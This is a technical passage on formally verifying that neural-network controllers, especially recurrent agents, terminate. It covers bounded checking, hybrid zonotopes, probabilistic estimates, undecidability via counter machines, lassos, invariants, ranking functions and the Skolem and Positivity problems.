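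Termination is an easier case because stating it requires only the quantifier "on every path". A single run that misses the goal for K steps refutes it, and such a run is quick to check. Akintunde and colleagues proved that bounded safety, which a single bad run also refutes, is coNP-complete, so verifying it is about as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. The same argument applies to termination within K steps if the size of the problem includes all K steps. It also covers recurrent agents, because the hidden state can be treated as part of the environment's state, which the agent reads and rewrites at every step.

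How a tool organises the paths can greatly affect its running time. Akintunde and colleagues compared putting all the paths into a single mixed-integer program with giving each path its own program. They tested both on FrozenLake, a three-by-three grid of icy tiles with two holes. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one, but it may slip and move to the left or right of its chosen direction. Proving that it avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds with the single program and 10 seconds with separate ones. For ten steps, the separate programs took 111 seconds, while the single program hit its one-hour limit. Separate programs did well partly because there was only one starting state, so the tool could compute each next state exactly and discard many paths without solving a program.

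The agent failed a second test, which checked, for each k from 1 to 10, whether it was at the goal after k steps on every path. This result reveals little about the network, because no agent could pass. The starting corner has walls on two sides, so whichever direction the agent chooses, one of the three possible moves runs into a wall and leaves it where it is. The environment can therefore keep the agent in the corner forever.

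If the three moves are equally likely, an agent that tries to leave the corner has a 1 in 59,049 chance of staying there for ten consecutive steps. A worst-case property must hold for that run too. Before trying to verify termination, an engineer should check that at least one strategy could guarantee it. If none could, the engineer should restrict what the environment may do or verify a probabilistic property instead.

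### Working backward from the goal

The three mixed-integer methods handle one query at a time. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead compute the whole set of states a system can reach and store it as a hybrid zonotope. An ordinary zonotope is a simple kind of star set in which each weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1. In a hybrid zonotope, some weights must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations may link the weights. For example, if b is either −1 or 1 and c is anywhere between −1 and 1, the possible values of 2b + c form two separate intervals, from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3.

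Hybrid zonotopes suit ReLU networks because a two-valued weight can select which of a ReLU's two linear pieces applies. Each unstable ReLU adds one such weight, four continuous weights and three equations. The exact star method may produce exponentially many sets, but a hybrid zonotope remains a single description whose size grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs. Checking whether the set overlaps another region can still take exponential time, because it requires solving a mixed-integer program.

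Zhang and Xu keep each start paired with the state it leads to after t steps. These pairs can be used to find the states reachable from given starts, or the starts that lead to a given region. The second computation could serve as a termination test, although Zhang and Xu don't present it as one. The test would compute, for each t from 1 to K, the set of starts whose state after t steps is outside the goal. In a deterministic system each start has only one run, so a start is a counterexample exactly when it belongs to all K sets. If no permitted start belongs to all of them, the controller terminates within K steps. In an environment with wind, a start could belong to all K sets even though each of its runs reaches the goal at some step, so the test could raise false alarms.

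To save time, the user can limit the number of two-valued weights. The method then ranks the unstable ReLUs across all layers and steps by the area of the triangle that would replace each one. If a unit's input ranges from L to U, this area is −LU/2, so a range from −1 to 3 gives 1.5 and a range from −0.1 to 3 gives 0.15. The units with the largest areas stay exact, and triangles replace the rest. The resulting sets contain every reachable state but may be too large, and raising the limit can only tighten them.

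The main example has two carts joined by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 units imitates the carts and another with 8 units controls them, so any proof applies to the imitation of the carts. The number of unstable units rose from 3 to 9 over the steps computed, so a limit of 9 gave exact sets, while a limit of 2 gave larger sets that contained them. Zhang and Xu also traced a small unsafe region back to the starting states that lead into it. They report no running times, and their networks are much smaller than the Lunar Lander agent, so it is unclear whether the method would be faster on a system of that size.

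### Probability instead of certainty

Marzari and Marchesini gave up certainty for speed. Their method, RNN-ProVe, analyzes one situation at a time, such as a grid cell next to an obstacle. The agent can reach the cell by many routes, which leave it with different hidden states, and some of these may make it drive into the obstacle. RNN-ProVe estimates what share of the feasible hidden states, those the agent can actually have in that cell, lead to the bad action. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

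During training, the method records which hidden states occur in which cells, and it trains a classifier to recognise feasible ones. It then draws hidden states at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts and runs the agent on each. The guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the estimate differs from the true share by no more than a stated error. Part of this error comes from the classifier and part from sampling. For the sampling part, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed for an error of at most e with confidence 1 − p:

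n ≥ ln(2/p)/(2e²)

With e = 0.02 and p = 0.0005, this is about 10,400 samples. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network, but halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Marzari and Marchesini compared RNN-ProVe with a method based on *POPQORN*'s linear bounds, using the same classifier. The table gives the average results for navigation agents, with a million random hidden states and 99% confidence.

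| Grid | Estimated share | Stated error | RNN-ProVe time | Time with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.42% | 1.0% | 0.03 s | 216 s |
| 8 × 8 | 13.37% | 1.05% | 0.02 s | 1,051 s |
| 16 × 16 | 0.79% | 2.61% | 0.02 s | over 45 min |

The errors are in percentage points, so the true share in the largest grid could be anywhere from zero to more than 3%. The classifier was essential because most randomly drawn hidden states never occur in a real run. Without it, the estimates were 24%, 21% and 5%.

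The stated error also relies heavily, perhaps too heavily, on the classifier. In the largest grid, the classifier was wrong about 1.6% of the time in validation and accepted 12.7% of the random hidden states. If it was wrong equally often on the random states, and every mistake was a false acceptance, about 13% of the accepted states would be infeasible, which could shift the estimate by much more than 2.61 points. The recorded hidden states also come from training, so the method may miss situations the agent rarely or never met there.

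RNN-ProVe checks single actions, so it can't show that an agent arrives within K steps, or detect one that goes round in circles. If the environment is random and an engineer can simulate it, sampling whole runs is a more direct test. Suppose 10,000 independent runs, each with a random start, all reach the goal within K steps. If more than 0.046% of runs overran the limit, the chance of seeing no overrun would be below 1%, so the engineer can conclude with 99% confidence that the overrun rate is 0.046% or less. This works for any network, including an LSTM, and the confidence calculation doesn't get harder as K grows. But the rate is an average over starts, so an agent could fail every time from one small group of starts and still pass.

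## Can termination be proved with no fixed step limit?

Engineers can prove termination without a fixed step limit for many controllers, but no algorithm can decide for every controller whether it terminates. This is because a recurrent network can carry out any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

### Running a program on a network

Siegelmann and Sontag established this in the 1990s for networks whose units use a ReLU cut off at 1. Hyötyniemi later did the same for ordinary ReLUs by making a recurrent network simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) adapts this construction to a network that controls an environment.

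A two-counter machine is a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. A line can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter unless it is already 0, or jump to another line if a counter is 0. The program stops when it reaches the last line. Even for programs this simple, no algorithm can always decide whether the machine reaches the last line.

The network's state consists of three numbers: the current line p and the two counters. One pass through the network carries out one instruction. For each line ℓ, the network computes a switch, which can be written as

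a_ℓ = ReLU(ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ))

The switch is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 when p is any other whole number. For line 4, p = 3 gives 0, p = 4 gives 1, and p = 5 gives ReLU(2 − 2) = 0.

The instructions are now easy to write. To add 1 to a counter c on line ℓ, the network adds a_ℓ to it. To subtract 1, it replaces c with ReLU(c − a_ℓ). A jump to line m when c = 0 uses the expression ReLU(a_ℓ − c), which is 1 only if line ℓ is the current one and c is 0:

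new p = p + a_ℓ + (m − ℓ − 1) · ReLU(a_ℓ − c)

This gives m if the machine jumps and ℓ + 1 if it moves on to the next line.

If the score of "stop" is the switch for the last line and the score of "go" is 0.5, the controller terminates exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided termination for every controller would therefore also decide halting for every program.

Schilling and Zimmermann's network needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the problem is undecidable even for a single starting state. One hidden layer is also enough for undecidability if the state may contain more numbers. The network then takes seven steps to carry out each instruction, and a 1 that circulates through seven extra units marks the steps at which a result is complete.

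A perturbation radius above zero doesn't make the problem easier, because a network can give its first input a weight of zero. All permitted inputs then produce the same run, and deciding whether that run ends is as hard as before.

The argument requires counters that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to a controller on a real computer. Such a controller has a finite number of possible states, but usually too many for finiteness to help in practice.

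Hosseini and colleagues proved their undecidability result for agents with memory in a similar way. They also found a mistake in an earlier proof by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues for agents without memory. That proof built a step function out of ReLUs, but a step function jumps, and any finite combination of ReLUs is continuous. The switch above avoids the problem because it only has to be correct at whole numbers. Schilling and Zimmermann's controller has no memory, so their proof also covers the case that the faulty proof was meant to settle.

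### Trying one limit after another

An engineer can still use the exact methods for a fixed limit by verifying the property for K = 1, then K = 2, and so on. If some K works for every permitted input, this search finds it, given enough time. The covering argument from the section on the formal property shows that such a K exists if the set of inputs is closed and bounded and every run stops, including the runs that follow the other branch of a tie.

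If some input keeps the controller running forever, the search never ends, because a counterexample to a fixed step limit shows only that a run exceeds that limit. Suppose a second procedure could recognise every endless run. For any controller with a single starting state and no ties, one of the two procedures would eventually answer, so running them side by side would decide termination, which is impossible. Any sound method for finding endless runs must therefore miss some of them.

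Schilling and Zimmermann prove a similar one-sided result about whether *some* permitted start reaches the goal. They write real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and represent the network as an automaton that reads those strings. When the environment can be represented the same way, a search that adds one step at a time will eventually find a successful start if one exists. Environments that switch between several linear rules qualify, including some models of adaptive cruise control.

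The table shows which answers each method can give to the question of whether every run eventually stops. "Yes" means the method can give this answer for some controllers, not for all. The first three rows agree with the classification by Hosseini and colleagues, who don't use ranking functions.

| Method | Can prove that every run stops | Can prove that some run never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Checking K = 1, 2, 3, … | yes | no |
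| Lasso (a run that returns to an earlier state) | no | yes |
| Invariant set that excludes stopping | no | yes |
| Ranking function | yes | no |

### Lassos

A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state without stopping, like the toy controller's run from x = 0.9. A deterministic system must then repeat the loop forever, and a system in an uncertain environment can do so if the same perturbations recur.

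Hosseini and colleagues define a lasso correctly, but their pseudocode tests for a weaker condition. It computes the set of states the system can be in after each step, leaving out those that have reached the goal. If the sets for two steps overlap, it reports that the system can run forever. But one run may pass through the shared state at the earlier step and a different run at the later one.

This goes wrong for the windless robot from the previous section, which moves 1 per step and has to end a step within 0.5 of the goal. Suppose it can start anywhere between 1.5 and 2.7 from the goal. A robot that starts at 2.7 is at 1.7 after one step, which is also a permitted start. The set of positions after one step therefore overlaps the set of starting positions, so the pseudocode would report an endless run, although every robot arrives within three steps.

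The error doesn't arise in a deterministic system with a single starting state, because both sets come from the same run. It is less likely in a system with memory, because the hidden states must also match. To rule it out, the solver should search for a single run, with one set of variables per step, in which the complete state at step t equals the complete state at an earlier step. The mixed-integer encoding used by Hosseini and colleagues already has variables for every step, so this requires only a few more constraints, which their software may already include.

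A lasso search also needs exact sets, because an overlap between the looser sets from bound propagation proves nothing.

### Invariant sets

Some endless runs never repeat a state. Consider a controller with h_t = ReLU(0.5h_(t−1) + 0.5) that starts at 0 and stops once its state exceeds 2.5. Its state goes through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it, so the controller never stops and never repeats a state. A lasso search over the real numbers cannot detect this endless run, however long the search continues.

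In this case, an invariant set proves that the controller never terminates. If the state is between 0 and 1, the next state is between 0.5 and 1, so the state can never leave the range [0, 1]. No state in this range stops the controller, so it runs forever. The range [0, 1] is also invariant for the original toy controller, since 2h − 1 is at most 1 whenever h is at most 1. Therefore, every run that starts in this range is endless.

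Unlike a lasso search, this method can use an approximate set of states. The set may include states the controller never enters, as long as no step leads out of the set and none of its states triggers the stop signal.

Hosseini and colleagues require an invariant set to contain all the permitted starts, which makes it harder to refute termination. If the toy controller can start anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the set must include 1.1, but the run from 1.1 stops, so no suitable invariant exists. This is true even though every run that starts between 0.9 and 1, inclusive, continues forever. Restricting the search to some of the permitted starts, or to one start found by an attack, solves this problem, because a single endless run is enough to refute termination.

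They search for invariants in two ways. One begins with the permitted starting states and keeps adding the states reachable in another step until nothing new appears. For the toy controller with starts from 0.5 to 0.9, the state lies in [0.5, 0.9] after the first step, [0, 0.8] after the second and [0, 0.6] after the third. The first two ranges together cover [0, 0.9] and the third adds nothing new, so [0, 0.9] is invariant. The other search begins with every conceivable state and computes which states are reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until the remaining set has the desired property.

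Hosseini and colleagues tested the two searches on agents that balance a pole on a cart. They checked whether the pole's angle never exceeds ε and the cart stays near the centre. An agent with two layers of 16 units satisfied this property for all four values of ε, and the proofs took 5 to 12 seconds. An agent with one layer of 16 units failed all four tests, each within 3 seconds.

For a 32-unit agent, the tool proved in 41 seconds that the pole always stays within π/40, the smallest of the four angles. This proof also settles the question for the three larger angles, yet the tool took 7,571 seconds on π/20 and ran out of time on π/30 and π/10. The same searches could refute termination if "the pole stays up" were replaced with "the agent stays outside the goal".

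Whether a search finds an invariant often depends on the shape of the sets it uses. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) gives an example where the aim is to prove that a car never collides with the car it is following. The car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The agent driving the following car has no memory and can only speed up or slow down.

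Boxes fail because they bound each car's position separately, so the computed range of distances between the cars eventually includes zero. Octagons also bound the sums and differences of pairs of quantities, which keeps the distance above zero. But both cars keep moving down the road, so every step produces new positions and the search never finishes. Bacci and colleagues succeeded with a shape that bounds the distance between the cars but not their positions on the road. A controller that counts its own steps could cause the same problem in a termination proof, since its counter has a new value at every step.

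*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, by Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, uses time-dependent bounds, which are also invariants. For example, if a unit starts at 0 and gains at most 0.1 per step, then h_t ≤ 0.1t. To prove this, we only need to check that a unit satisfying the bound at one step also satisfies it at the next, so the computation needed doesn't grow with the length of the run.

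Such bounds generally suit a finite horizon chosen in advance. The bound 0.1t shows that the unit stays at or below 2.5 for the first 25 steps, but it cannot show this from step 26 onwards, even if the unit levels off at 1. Only a bound with zero slope gives a fixed limit for all time. The method also assumes that the inputs come from outside, so a termination proof would still have to account for how the controller's own choices affect its later inputs.

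### The pendulum test

Hosseini and colleagues applied bounded checking and lasso search to the pendulum property described earlier, that the free end eventually reaches a height of at least 1 − ε. They tested three agents from an uncertain starting position, searching up to 20 steps with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

Checking the agent with 10 recurrent units took about three minutes or less for each value of ε. Checking the one with 20 units took 2,156 seconds for ε = 0.15 and between 5,314 and 6,903 seconds for the three smaller values. For the agent with two layers of 10 units, the check took 8,626 seconds for ε = 0.15 and timed out for the other three values. Bound propagation alone settled none of the twelve cases.

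Hosseini and colleagues rate the agent that was fastest to verify as the worst of the three, so a short verification time doesn't mean that an agent is good. A time below the limit can also mean that the tool searched all 20 steps without reaching a verdict.

A verifier could reuse its answers across the four questions about each agent instead of starting again for each ε. If every run reaches 0.99, every run also reaches 0.85, and a run that never reaches 0.85 never reaches 0.99.

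The flaw in the lasso pseudocode matters here because the starting position is uncertain. If the software follows the pseudocode literally, a report that some run never swings up could be wrong. An engineer can check such a report by extracting a single starting position and following the run from there to see whether its complete state repeats.

### Ranking functions

An engineer can prove that every run stops by finding a ranking function V, which assigns a number to each state. V must never be negative while the controller continues, and it must fall by at least a fixed amount c > 0 at every step. A run that starts with V = v can then last at most v/c + 1 steps.

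Consider a controller that counts down with a single unit:

h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1) + x_t)

The state h_t starts at 0, the first input is x, and each choice of "go" makes the next input −1. The score of "go" is h_t and the score of "stop" is 1, so the controller continues while h_t is above 1. With x = 3.2, the state takes the values 3.2, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.2, and the controller stops at the fourth step.

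V can be h_t. Whenever the controller continues, h_t is above 1, so V is positive and the ReLU has no effect on the next subtraction. So V falls by exactly 1 at each step, and every run ends. The output length is x rounded up, or 1 if x is below 1.

This proof works for every real number x, although no single step limit K is enough for all of them. Checking K = 1, 2, 3 and so on would never finish on that unbounded set of inputs.

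If a termination proof relies on a quantity that decreases but stays above a lower bound, the quantity must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step. For example, suppose a controller starts with a positive state, halves it at every step, and continues as long as it is positive. The state keeps falling and never goes below zero, but the controller never stops.

Ranking functions can also be hard to find, even for tiny networks. The toy controller from the first section stops for every x above 1 and at most 1.2, but takes longer the closer x is to 1. A suitable ranking function is

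V = log₂(1.5/(h_t − 1))

The distance h_t − 1 doubles at every step, so V falls by exactly 1, and V is never negative while the state is at most 2.5. At x = 1.1, V starts at about 3.9, and the controller continues four times before it stops. No ranking function made of finitely many linear pieces would work, because such a function is bounded for states between 1 and 2.5, while the number of steps grows without limit as the starting state approaches 1. A search restricted to functions that a mixed-integer program can encode would therefore fail on this controller.

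When V is piecewise linear and the controller is a ReLU network, a solver can check a proposed V by analyzing only one step of the network. It searches for a state where the controller continues but V is negative or falls by less than c. If V is valid only on some states, an invariant set can show that the controller never leaves them. The self-terminating decoders described earlier have a built-in ranking function, since the logarithm of the probability of not stopping falls by at least a fixed amount at every step.

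### Linear loops

ReLUs make termination undecidable, but termination is difficult to decide even in a linear system, where the next state is a fixed matrix times the current one and the continue margin is a weighted sum of the state's entries. A ReLU network can simulate such a system by storing each number z as the pair ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), whose difference is z.

The margins then form a linear recurrence sequence, in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous d terms. The Fibonacci numbers are an example with d = 2. The smallest possible d is the sequence's order. The Positivity Problem is to decide whether all the terms are at least 0. This is equivalent to deciding whether the controller runs forever from one given start, except for how a margin of exactly 0 is treated.

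The Skolem Problem asks whether any term is exactly 0. As *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) notes, this is equivalent to asking whether a simple program loop over whole numbers terminates. One sequence shows how long the wait can be:

u_(n+3) = 2u_(n+2) − 4u_(n+1) + 4u_n, beginning 0, 0, 1

Its zeros are at positions 0, 1, 4, 6, 13 and 52. A loop that stops when the sequence reaches zero and starts just after position 13 runs until position 52. If it starts just after position 52, it never stops. Mathematicians can bound the number of isolated zeros in a sequence of a given order, but they have no general bound on the position of the last one, so they don't know how far they need to search.

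An algorithm for Positivity would also solve Skolem. For a linear recurrence sequence of integers u_n, the numbers u_n² − 1 also form a linear recurrence sequence, and none of them is negative exactly when no u_n is 0.

In July 2026, *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, by Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, described both problems as open. In November 2026, *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* still described them as unsolved.

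Algorithms can solve the Skolem Problem for sequences up to order 4, and Positivity up to order 5, or order 9 if the characteristic polynomial of the recurrence has no repeated roots. *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (Bacik, 2025) settled the last remaining case of Skolem at order 4. Solving Positivity for all sequences of order 6 would require major advances on how closely fractions can approximate certain numbers. Bacik and colleagues give a specific sequence of order 6 for which they can't solve the Skolem Problem, and one of order 10 for which they can't solve Positivity.

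Some questions are easier to decide for many sequences at once than for a single one. *Eventual Nonnegativity of a Matrix Is in P* (2026) gives a fast algorithm for deciding whether the powers of a matrix eventually have no negative entries, but the same question about one chosen entry is still open in general. Tiwari showed in 2004 how to decide whether a linear loop stops from *every* real starting point, but no general method is known for one given starting point.

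A perturbation set contains more than one starting point, but not all of them. Akshay, Bazille and colleagues studied this case in *On Robustness for the Skolem and Positivity Problems* (2022), asking whether a sequence avoids zero, or avoids negative numbers, from every starting point in a ball. If the ball is given in advance, this is again as hard as open problems about approximating numbers by fractions. It is decidable whether the property holds for *some* small enough ball around a given starting point.

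When the starts form a box, the question reduces to the ordinary Positivity Problem at each corner. At each step the margin is a linear function of the start, so its lowest value over the box is at a corner. If the margin never becomes negative from any corner, it therefore never becomes negative from any start in the box.

The opposite question is whether the controller eventually stops from every starting state, and checking only the corners of the starting box can give the wrong answer. Suppose the state is a pair (p, q), each step leaves p unchanged and multiplies q by −2, and the margin is p + q. Let p start between 0.9 and 1.1 and q between −0.1 and 0.1. From all four corners, the growing swings in q make the margin negative by the sixth step, so the controller stops. But if q starts at exactly 0, the margin stays at p and the controller runs forever. These starting states form a single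 line through the middle of the box, which a random test would almost certainly miss.
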